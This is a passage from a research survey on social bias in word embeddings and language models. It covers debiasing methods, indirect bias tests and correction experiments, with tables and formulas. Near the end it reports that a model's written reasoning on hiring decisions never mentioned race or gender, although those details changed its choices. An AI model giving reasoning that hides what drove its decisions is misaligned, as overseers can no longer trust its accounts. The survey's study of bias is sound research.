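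The August draft raised three objections to editing embeddings. One was that bias cannot be separated from meaning. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that embeddings absorb the whole range of human biases, not just a few that someone can name and subtract, and that removing them from the embedding necessarily harms accuracy. The historian Ben Schmidt, who had proposed a simpler way of removing gender from embeddings in 2015, objected in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016) that an embedding is only a compressed table of which words occur together, and that closeness in such a table is not the same as meaning.

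The nearly unchanged test scores suggest that hard debiasing does little general damage. But in *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) tested analogies that any embedding should get right, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". Embeddings corrected by altering the training text did 19% better on these, on average, than embeddings corrected by subtraction. Subtraction therefore seems to remove some legitimate knowledge about gender along with the stereotypes.

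Another objection was that standards of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures, so no definition written into an algorithm would last. Change over time is the smaller problem, since anyone who keeps the original embedding can revise the word list and repeat the calculation. Disagreement between people today is harder to handle. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only American raters, partly because gender associations vary by culture, but people anywhere might use the resulting embedding.

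The third objection was that some tasks, such as studying old job advertisements, require knowledge of inequality. Hard debiasing would remove that knowledge because it makes each neutral occupation equally close to both words of every equalised pair. If those pairs included the male and female words from the draft's occupation test, every occupation would score zero, and the 0.90 correlation with labour statistics would disappear.

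Both sides accepted that the right treatment depends on the use, and they differed mainly over what the default should be. Kalai told KPBS that health advertising and research on bias might need the original associations. Narayanan told MIT Technology Review (2016) that what counts as a terrible prejudice in one application could be the meaning someone wants in another. Schmidt suspected that the whole dispute might be about whether engineers should correct embeddings before distributing them or when using them.

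Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described AI as perception followed by action and wanted to correct the action. They called editing the embedding "fairness through blindness" and argued that it gives a system an incomplete picture of the world. They noted that people can hold implicit biases and still follow a rule against acting on them. For example, a person can know that women used to be confined to the home and that gender need not determine anyone's role now. They proposed giving AI systems a similar explicit component, which people could program or train to avoid expressing prejudice.

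Bryson (2017) pointed out that a phone's text prediction already works this way in a simple form. It learns from ordinary usage which word is likely to come next, but it never completes certain words, because a wrong guess would be socially unacceptable.

The phone is an easy case, however, because a programmer can block the single unacceptable word. A program that ranks résumés might discriminate through thousands of slightly lower scores, none of which is objectionable on its own. The draft had no working system for such cases and conceded that its approach had no straightforward algorithm. Schmidt objected on practical grounds that nobody needs a professional ethicist to know that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult one before changing an embedding would amount to telling them to do nothing.

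The argument from an incomplete picture is also stronger for some patterns than for others. Bryson's example of a false bias is the strong association people still make between the left hand and badness. Bryson traces it to old beliefs that almost no Europeans have held for centuries. Removing this association would not make anyone's picture of hands less accurate, though it would remove evidence of what people once believed. The draft itself also suggested choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, which would change a system's perception just as editing its vectors would.

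### Gender in the neighbouring words

Both sides knew that gender could survive indirectly. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much of the similarity between two neutral words comes from gender:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec v-\cos(\vec w_\perp,\vec v_\perp)}{\vec w\cdot\vec v}$$

Here $\vec w_\perp$ is the vector for *w* without its gender component. For "receptionist" and "softball", the result was 67%, so most of their similarity came from both words leaning female. After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up the list of occupations closest to softball, and "receptionist" moved down.

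This example is probably not typical. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the gender component was only 0.08. The gender direction adds 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to the similarity of two words that both lean female by that much. Subtracting so little leaves most words with the same neighbours as before.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used words' neighbours to recover the gender groupings after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort their hard-debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% for guessing. After the correction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver"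 and "teacher".

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it guess the lean of 4,000 others.

| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping the 1,000 most gendered words | 99.9% correct | 92.5% correct |
| Guessing the lean of 4,000 other words | 98.25% correct | 88.88% correct |
| Correlation between an occupation's original lean and its number of male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

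A second method, which other researchers had designed to confine gender to one coordinate during training, did little better. The classifier was still right 96.53% of the time on the vectors without that coordinate.

These results matter because a program that makes decisions can learn from the same clues. In Gonen and Goldberg's example, a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions might learn to favour men without ever seeing a candidate's gender, because words that men use more often remain close together. Each such word acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for the removed information. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that prejudice could return through proxies.

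Some of the associations Gonen and Goldberg recovered are not prejudice, though. The most female words in their experiments included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate these words by topic even if the vectors contained no trace of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had deliberately kept football words together and fashion words together, because an embedding without topics would be useless. The experiments show that gender is easy to infer from the debiased vectors, but they don't measure how much of the remaining association is unjust.

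The result is a problem for hard debiasing. The correction hides the pattern from the people most likely to look for it openly, such as a historian who applies the draft's occupation test, but a hiring program can still learn it from the proxies.

A more fundamental approach is to alter the training text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues gave each document an even chance of having its gendered words and first names swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" might become "the man cleaned the kitchen". They paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were about as common and as strongly gendered. In the resulting embeddings, groups of the most gendered words were on average 49% less pure by gender, a substantial but partial improvement.

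Their tests also show how much the effect of subtraction depends on the word lists used. On Wikipedia text, hard debiasing barely changed the WEAT effect size for the association of male and female names with career and family, from 1.88 to 1.81. A version that also equalised thousands of first names and removed two gender dimensions instead of one reduced it to 0.85.

Later researchers subtracted further directions, until no linear test could find gender in what was left. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, observe that nonlinear tests still can. They train two networks together on the vectors that a language model computes for a text. One turns each vector, *X*, into a new one, *Z*, and the other tries to rebuild *X* from *Z* and a gender label, *C*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between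 *Z* and *C*. If both goals were met perfectly, the information that *Z* shares with *X* would be:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)$$

The right-hand side is all the information in *X* that cannot be inferred from the gender label, so *Z* would lose only gender. In experiments, Simai and colleagues' method comes closer to this ideal than earlier methods, but the proof assumes that gender is statistically independent of everything worth keeping, which they call idealised. When gender is not independent of other content, they note, no method can remove all of the gender information and keep all of the rest.

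Occupations are a clear case of entanglement. If 80% of nurses are women, a program that knows only that someone is a nurse can guess that person's gender correctly 80% of the time. The only way to prevent this is to obscure the fact that the person is a nurse. "Bias is meaning" was therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is close to the truth for patterns that follow real differences between groups. Removing those patterns also removes some information about meaning, and better algebra cannot prevent that loss.

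### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbots come much closer than embeddings to the design that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wanted. An embedding does nothing by itself, so any rule about conduct has to sit in another program. A chatbot learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and much of its conduct in later stages. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this division inside models such as Llama 3.1. They copied pieces of a model's internal activity from a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, into a false one, such as that Seattle is in France, and recorded which pieces made the model judge the false statement true. The locations in the model where this worked were almost the same before and after later training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher, but the internal direction that governs refusals of harmful requests changed.

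That is encouraging for the idea of correcting conduct while leaving knowledge alone, but the two are not completely separate. Du and colleagues tested simple facts about cities, numbers and the like, not associations with social groups. They also found that later training adds new representations of knowledge. Later training can change inherited patterns too, as when it made OLMo 3 more likely to write a female character.

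Training a model to behave well in one setting also doesn't ensure that it will behave well in another. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that later training made Llama 3 reject openly racist associations but made it more likely to link "black" with negative words in indirect tests. Steering a smaller version of the model to represent race reduced the effect. This supports the 2016 slogan that "awareness is better than blindness", though it also shows that a rule against prejudice may fail when a model does not detect that the rule applies. The phone's list of blocked words doesn't have this weakness, because it is separate from the model.

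The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues carries over less well to chatbots. An embedding has one fixed vector for "nurse", but a chatbot computes new ones for each sentence, so there is no single table to edit. Swapping names and genders in the training text would also do more harm in a chatbot. A document that gives a real politician the wrong name and sex only shifts some averages in an embedding, but a chatbot might repeat the error as fact.

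The advice to tailor the remedy to the application also works differently for chatbots. An engineer who put an embedding into a hiring program knew how it would be used, but a chatbot has many uses, and removing gender associations from its weights would affect all of them at once. Instructions can vary by task, which favours correcting the chatbot's behaviour rather than its weights.

However, correcting a model's behavior does not answer Bryson's question about who sets the norms. Users see only what a chatbot writes, so if a company trains it to write about nurses differently from the way people do, it could influence users' language just as much whether the training changes the model's representations or its behavior.

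## What tests find in current language models

Recent chatbots usually reject a stereotype when asked about it directly, but indirect tests often find the same stereotype in their choices. Researchers call such an association implicit bias, a term borrowed from psychology, but measuring it doesn't require assuming that a model has hidden attitudes.

### Direct and indirect questions

The gap was already wide in older models. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with African Americans and with African American English. The researchers gave the models texts such as tweets, in that dialect or in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. In one pair, the dialect version had "I be so happy" and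 the standard version had "I am so happy".

Hofmann and colleagues tested language models with adjectives from surveys of American stereotypes conducted between 1933 and 2012. GPT-4 most favoured "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when the question named African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for people who wrote in African American English. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers, and even more negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder cases.

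The comparison with 1933 is loose, because people in the surveys were asked about an ethnic group, while the models judged the writer of a short text. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models link any nonstandard English with ignorance or have a general bias against dialects, and found that neither explanation could account for the results. Training on human feedback made the models' answers about African Americans more positive but left the dialect associations in place, so the gap between the two grew.

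In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to many more stereotypes. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on direct tests. For example, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to identify the right person. They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, more than 33,000 prompts covering 21 stereotypes.

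In their word association test, a model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two group labels beside each. Half the words fit a stereotype of one group and half fit a stereotype of the other. The score adds up the stereotyped share of each half and subtracts 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{stereotyped labels in half 1}}{\text{words in half 1}}+\frac{\text{stereotyped labels in half 2}}{\text{words in half 2}}-1$$

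A score of 0 means no lean, and 1 means every label fits the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" beside 14 school subjects. It wrote "boy" beside five of the seven sciences and "girl" beside five of the seven humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. On average, the models leaned toward 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

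The direction of these results is more informative than their size. The test has no neutral option, and a model writes the whole list in one answer, so its first few labels probably influence the rest. A slight lean could therefore easily become eight out of eight. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race. When Bai and colleagues used names instead, they found smaller biases against African and Arab names and none against Asian or Hispanic ones.

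They also tested whether the models made biased decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to choose which of them would lead a workshop on weddings and which would lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, the biases were weaker in decisions than in the word lists, but they again appeared in 19 of the 21 topics. The models favoured gay candidates, so not all of the biases disadvantaged the minority.

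*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same gap in somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. It reports little stereotyping in direct tests and a good deal in indirect ones.

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test with and without reasoning. It used the 15 stereotypes that had given the most consistent results and ran each test 50 times.

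| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut Claude's score by more than two thirds and hardly changed Gemini's. The Claude result is the clearest, because the GPT row compares two different models and Llama was only told to think step by step.

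Apsel and Jones then tested words that carry no stereotype. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears near words for bad things, while "restore" usually appears near words for good things. The models picked up these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them, so reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values the models learned in later training, which cover race and gender but not words like "cause".

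The models may instead be recognising a famous kind of test. Apsel and Jones grant that reasoning models may just score better on this task while bias persists elsewhere. The benefit is also uncertain. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction in bias from reasoning across ten models. The models' average score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

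### What extra reasoning tokens mean

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people respond. As an equivalent for models, Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens a model used to reason. Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, then gave a rule, such as always putting men under "career" and women under "family". The model had to apply the rule to a single name, such as Steve. Other prompts reversed the rule. The task is trivial either way, so any difference in token count should come from which group is paired with which category.

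They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the prompt and 12,920 prompts per model. The table shows how many more tokens each model used, on average, when the rule went against the usual association.

| Model | Flowers and insects | Instruments and weapons | European and African American names | Men and women, career and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +62 | +84 | +192 | +29 |
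| DeepSeek-R1 | +63 | +54 | +9 | +32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +88 | +92 | +9 | +15 |
| Qwen3-8B | +202 | +158 | +22 | +6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +21 | +30 | −47 | −67 |

(The first, second and third columns pair the groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. Lee and Lai ran two more tests with other lists of names.)

Four of the models usually needed more tokens to go against a stereotype, with an average increase of 53% across the tests for o3-mini. But three of those four used far more extra tokens to call insects pleasant than to call African American names pleasant. Using extra tokens for insects is not prejudice in any meaningful sense, so for these models the extra tokens are better evidence that a pairing is unusual than that the model is hostile to a group.

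*The First Impression Problem* (Dang et al., 2026) supports this reading. It found that a model's early guess at an answer can trigger redundant reasoning on complex tasks in general, and that planting a guess changed how much reasoning followed. A rule that puts Steve under "family" probably conflicts with such a guess. The conflict shows that the model learned the association, but not whether it is harmless, accurate or prejudiced. Word embeddings had the same limitation.

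o3-mini is harder to explain. Its gap for names was three times its gap for flowers, although both conditions of the name test took so many tokens that the relative increase was smaller (58% against 97%). It may have spent many of those tokens on whether to answer at all, but OpenAI does not release the text of its reasoning, so Lee and Lai could not check.

Refusals are stronger evidence, because both versions of the name test require a model to call one racial group unpleasant, and an even-handed model would refuse both equally often. Of o3-mini's 761 refusals, 85% came when the rule made European American names unpleasant and African American names pleasant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 2,756 times, and 84% of its refusals came under the opposite rule. gpt-oss-20b refused the two versions about equally often. o3-mini's pattern could be partly due to the unusual pairing of words in the version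 it refused more. That could not contribute to Claude's pattern, which looks more like the product of training against racial stereotypes.

In the answers it did give, Claude also reversed the usual pattern, using more tokens to follow a racial or gender stereotype than to go against one. It still used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them. In its reasoning, Claude discussed the task's connection to bias far more than the other models did, and often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name. But recognising the test does not fully explain the reversal. If mentioning the test made the reasoning longer, Claude should have mentioned it more when following the usual association, but it did so only 441 times then, compared with 1,231 times when going against it. Lee and Lai do not settle on a cause.

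### Characters in stories

A model's results on word tests, such as sorting names into categories, may be a poor guide to bias in its fiction. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of how children's stories differ when a parent requests them for a son or a daughter, cites earlier work that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in long-form writing, including bedtime stories. This matters because people ask chatbots for stories more often than they ask them to sort names.

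In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open. They varied the animal, the setting and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories of up to three sentences. Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding* had earlier given almost the same task to 1,327 people, mostly readers of that site. The last column below counts only stories that gave the animal a gender.

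| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

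Talking bears have no real-world gender ratio, so the best available comparison is with what people write. By that standard, the models strongly amplify the bias. When people gave an animal a gender, they made it female about a quarter of the time, while the models did so about one time in twenty. Of 3,400 stories about a bear, eight had a female bear. Changing the temperature made little difference, so sampling words more randomly does not fix the problem.

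Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained models to use neutral wording as a safeguard, and that neutral characters have taken the place of female ones. The fairest comparison uses only stories set at a river, because the human survey used only that setting. In that setting, 66% of the models' stories were neutral, compared with 47% of people's. The models' share of masculine stories was 8 points lower than people's, and only 2.8% of their stories were feminine, compared with 13.4% of people's. Models also used neutral wording for nearly all birds and most cats, the animals that people most often made female.

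The differences between models fit the theory less well. If neutral wording displaced female characters, the most neutral models should have the most lopsided gendered stories. Mistral fits this pattern, but OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and came closest to the human balance, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and among the most lopsided. Neutral wording probably hides a masculine default more than it causes one.

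*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model-generated patients with real-world demographics for 18 medical conditions. o3-mini misrepresented patients' race for 78% of the conditions and their gender for 56%, while DeepSeek-R1 did so for 89% and 67%. Both models produced too many Black patients for diseases commonly associated with Black people, such as sarcoidosis and lupus, with a median error of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found a median error of 15% for GPT-4.

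Sarcoidosis and lupus are more common among Black Americans, so the models were exaggerating an accurate pattern. They may do this because they describe a typical patient each time instead of producing a representative sample of patients. Always choosing the most likely word causes the same kind of amplification, though here it could just as well come from the models' training.

### Associations in ten languages

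The largest of these studies, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), fixed one attribute of a story's character, such as a high income or a rural home, and recorded which other attributes the models added, instead of starting from a list of stereotypes. It combined 79 attribute values with 36 situations, such as a job interview, to make 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. The 23 models tested produced about 650,000 stories.

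They measured each association by its lift, which is how much more common an attribute *b* is among characters with attribute *a* than among characters in general:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 1% of a model's characters are Jewish but 3% of its rich characters are, the association between being rich and being Jewish has a lift of 3, even though 97% of the rich characters are not Jewish. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a five-point scale.

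All 23 models produced harmful associations in stories, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 benign ones each. All of them linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. More capable models, as judged by user ratings, did not produce fewer harmful associations and if anything produced slightly more. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations even though it scores 99.7% on the benchmark where GPT-4 had chosen "not enough info".

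About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as having little education, while they associated rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages linked to developing countries. This suggests that models learn many stereotypes from text in a particular language and do not just apply American ones in every language. A model that looks fair in English could still treat a group badly in Hindi or Italian.

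Lift compares a model's characters with its other characters, not with the world or the training text, so these counts don't show amplification. An association can have a high lift and still understate a real difference. The link between women and administrative jobs, which appeared in all ten languages, is accurate in many countries, but the raters still judged it harmful. The raters all lived in one country and 90% were White, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

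### Harsher answers to men

Some biases disadvantage a group that people don't expect. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) found that GPT-4 judged it more acceptable to abuse a man than a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It agreed with a woman using violence against a man to prevent it, but disagreed with a man using violence against a woman. The difference disappeared when the act was torture or when GPT-4 was asked directly to rank moral violations. GPT also attributed stereotypically masculine sentences, such as one about playing football with a cousin, to female writers more often than it attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to male writers.

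*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for gender bias in everyday advice. Si and colleagues wrote 1,298 scenarios, called GAMA-Bench, in which a user admits to treating someone badly and asks whether this was reasonable. In one, the user has spent money meant for feeding a couple's bees over the winter. After the scenarios were checked for hidden gender cues, Si and colleagues made two versions of each, identical except that one included "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". They sent both versions to ten models, and another model scored the answers.

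The table shows how often the answers put all the blame on the narrator for five of the models.

| Model | Conflicts with a partner: man | Conflicts with a partner: woman | Public conflicts: man | Public conflicts: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
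| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

All ten models blamed men more than women, both in conflicts with a partner and in public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. In conflicts with a partner, the average gap was 23 percentage points, and answers to men also used more punitive words and showed less empathy. In public conflicts, the gap was 6 points, and most models rated men's and women's conduct as almost equally serious.

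The scoring seems sound. When Si and colleagues replaced the scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.4, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender also mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

In the partner scenarios, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend, so the larger gap could come from harshness toward men, protectiveness toward women as victims, or both. The public scenarios never give the other person's gender, so they better isolate the effect of the narrator's gender, but they involve less intimate conduct. Scenarios with same-sex couples would help separate these explanations.

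The gap in full blame was 26 points for invading a partner's privacy and 21 for controlling a partner's money, compared with 19 for minor violence. Differences in physical strength can't account for that pattern. A defender of the models could say that the same act deserves a sterner answer when a man does it to a woman, because he is on average more dangerous than a woman who mistreats a man. This argument works best for physical violence, where punitive wording did show its largest gap.

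Attitudes in the training text are likely part of the cause. Writing about abusive relationships mostly describes men as the abusers, and a model that learned from it would tend to continue a man's confession in the same way. Fulgu and Capraro's results also fit this explanation. GPT-4 protected women from abuse but not from torture, though a general reluctance to see women hurt should have covered both. Abuse is much more central than torture to public debate about gender.

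Later training seems to add to the pattern. Si and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 and found that models trained to follow instructions often had a larger gap in punitive wording than the pretrained model. Larger models also had larger gaps, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce them. Le Jeune and colleagues found a related tendency when models rated the harm of the associations in StereoTales. Compared with human raters, the models overestimated harm for gender and underestimated it for age, income, education and religion. Safety training has long focused on gender, which may have made models especially sensitive to it.

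Although models are sensitive to gender, they don't apply a consistent standard to it. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested made most chief executives women, while those that Finkley and colleagues tested made almost no animals female. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not trained models for that case, as developers almost certainly had for doctors and flight attendants. If they are right, later training has changed the answers in situations that developers thought to check and left an older default in the others. The defaults also change between releases. GPT-5.1 wrote masculine animals far more often than GPT-4o did. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, so the direction and size of particular biases may already be different in current chatbots.

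## Experiments in correcting language models

Researchers have tried to weaken inherited patterns by changing the training text, training models on preferred answers, adding instructions to the prompt, and editing a model's internal activity. Several methods work well on a narrow task, but success on one test has poorly predicted success on others.

### Changing the training text

Rewriting text is more selective than filtering out abusive pages. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps words that identify one group for words that identify another, then trains the model on both the original and the altered sentences. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words in text used to train word embeddings. Swapping doesn't remove information about a group that is contained in the other words.

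In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this with their own method on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, so 50 means no preference.

| Version of Llama 2 | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
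|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.30 | 67.60 | 70.60 | 63.00 |
| Trained on rewritten text | 58.33 | 71.40 | 64.03 | 67.24 |
| Trained to equalise predictions | 54.07 | 55.64 | 55.45 | 53.17 |

Training on rewritten text reduced gender stereotyping but increased racial stereotyping on both benchmarks. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reports that this kind of training works well for some categories of bias but generalises poorly to others.

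The method in the last row needs no collection of rewritten text. Lan and colleagues build sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and record the model's probabilities for the next word, *p₁* to *pₙ*. Training then reduces the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each set of probabilities and their mean:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\left(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\right)$$

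The result is zero only when the model predicts the same words for every group. If "nurse" has a probability of 70% after "young woman" and 30% after "young man", training pulls both toward 50%. It would do this even if the difference were accurate, because the formula doesn't take facts about the world into account. Training can also overshoot. TinyBERT, a small model, went from 58.16 to 46.22 on CrowS-Pairs, which means it ended up favoring sentences that reverse the stereotype.

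*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested diffusion language models on 11 social categories and found the most bias for age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability. A similar correction, made through training, lowered the bias scores, but the ranking of the categories stayed much the same unless the scores fell almost to zero.

### Training on preferred answers

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of later training on bias with 9,232 prompts, most of them about the words "black" and "white". When asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons and other bad things, the pretrained Llama 3 70B gave biased answers 49.6% of the time, and the version with later training did so 8.13% of the time. When the model had to sort words between "black" and "white" instead, it assigned the negative ones to "black" 64.1% of the time before later training and 91.4% after it, compared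 with the 50% expected from random sorting.

The last figure probably overstates the racial prejudice. Sun and colleagues found that the trained model mostly processed the two words as colours, and English links black with bad things in many phrases unrelated to race. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure was 38.5%.

They then took internal activity from a prompt that was clearly about race and inserted it where an 8-billion-parameter version was processing "black" and "white". The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Later training therefore seems to leave the association itself in place.

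### Instructions in the prompt

Anyone can try to reduce a model's bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much bias remains, using sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For example, a sentence might mention a carpenter and a nurse and add that "she" was late, and the model has to pick the person "she" refers to. The grammar determines the answer in half the sentences, and in the other half the pronoun could refer to either person.

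For each of 40 occupations, the gap is how often the model picked the occupation with a male pronoun minus how often it picked it with a female one. The bias score is the average size of these gaps. The correlation between these gaps and those in the model's raw next-word predictions shows whether the same occupations leaned toward the same pronoun in both. These results are for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Correct on clear sentences | Bias score | Correlation with raw predictions |
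|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.9% | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 94.2% | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 94.0% | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 90.3% | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes about "most" workers | 96.0% | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| Reversed stereotypes about "all" workers | 87.9% | 18.1% | −0.62 |

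The plain instruction hardly helped, and asking the model to reflect on stereotypes made things slightly worse. Placeholders removed most of the bias but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. The last two prompts countered one distortion with another, using statements such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. The "all" version clearly overcorrected, with 95% accuracy on sentences that go against a stereotype and 80% on those that fit one.

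None of these effects carried over reliably to other models. With placeholders, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher in Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, and with reversed stereotypes it was still 0.87 in Falcon.

The bias can shrink while its pattern across occupations persists, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the bias is as large as before. In Llama 3 70B, the score was 22.0% in raw predictions and 9.9% when the model answered an ordinary question, with a correlation of at least 0.94. Instruction tuning had a similar but weaker effect on Mistral 7B, lowering the score from 40.9% to 34.1% with a correlation of 0.99.

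### Hiring with realistic detail

Anti-bias instructions had looked more successful in hiring tests, where researchers give a model résumés that are identical except for the names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that any of four such instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

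The gaps returned, reaching up to 12 percentage points, and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. When given Meta's description of itself, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having the models write out their reasoning first removed these gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back.

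The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment favoured White names, so simple imitation of past hiring is an unlikely explanation. Later training is a more likely one, though Karvonen and Marks's experiment doesn't isolate its effect. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the details indicating race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

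Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the internal activity of four open models. They ran invented decision scenarios through each model, some about White people and some about Black people, and averaged the activity for each group at every layer. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gives a direction of length 1, *u*, that tracks race. The midpoint between the two groups along that direction is *b*. As the model reads a résumé, a program replaces each activity vector, *v*, with:

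$$\vec v\,'=\vec v-\big(\vec v\cdot\vec u-b\big)\,\vec u$$

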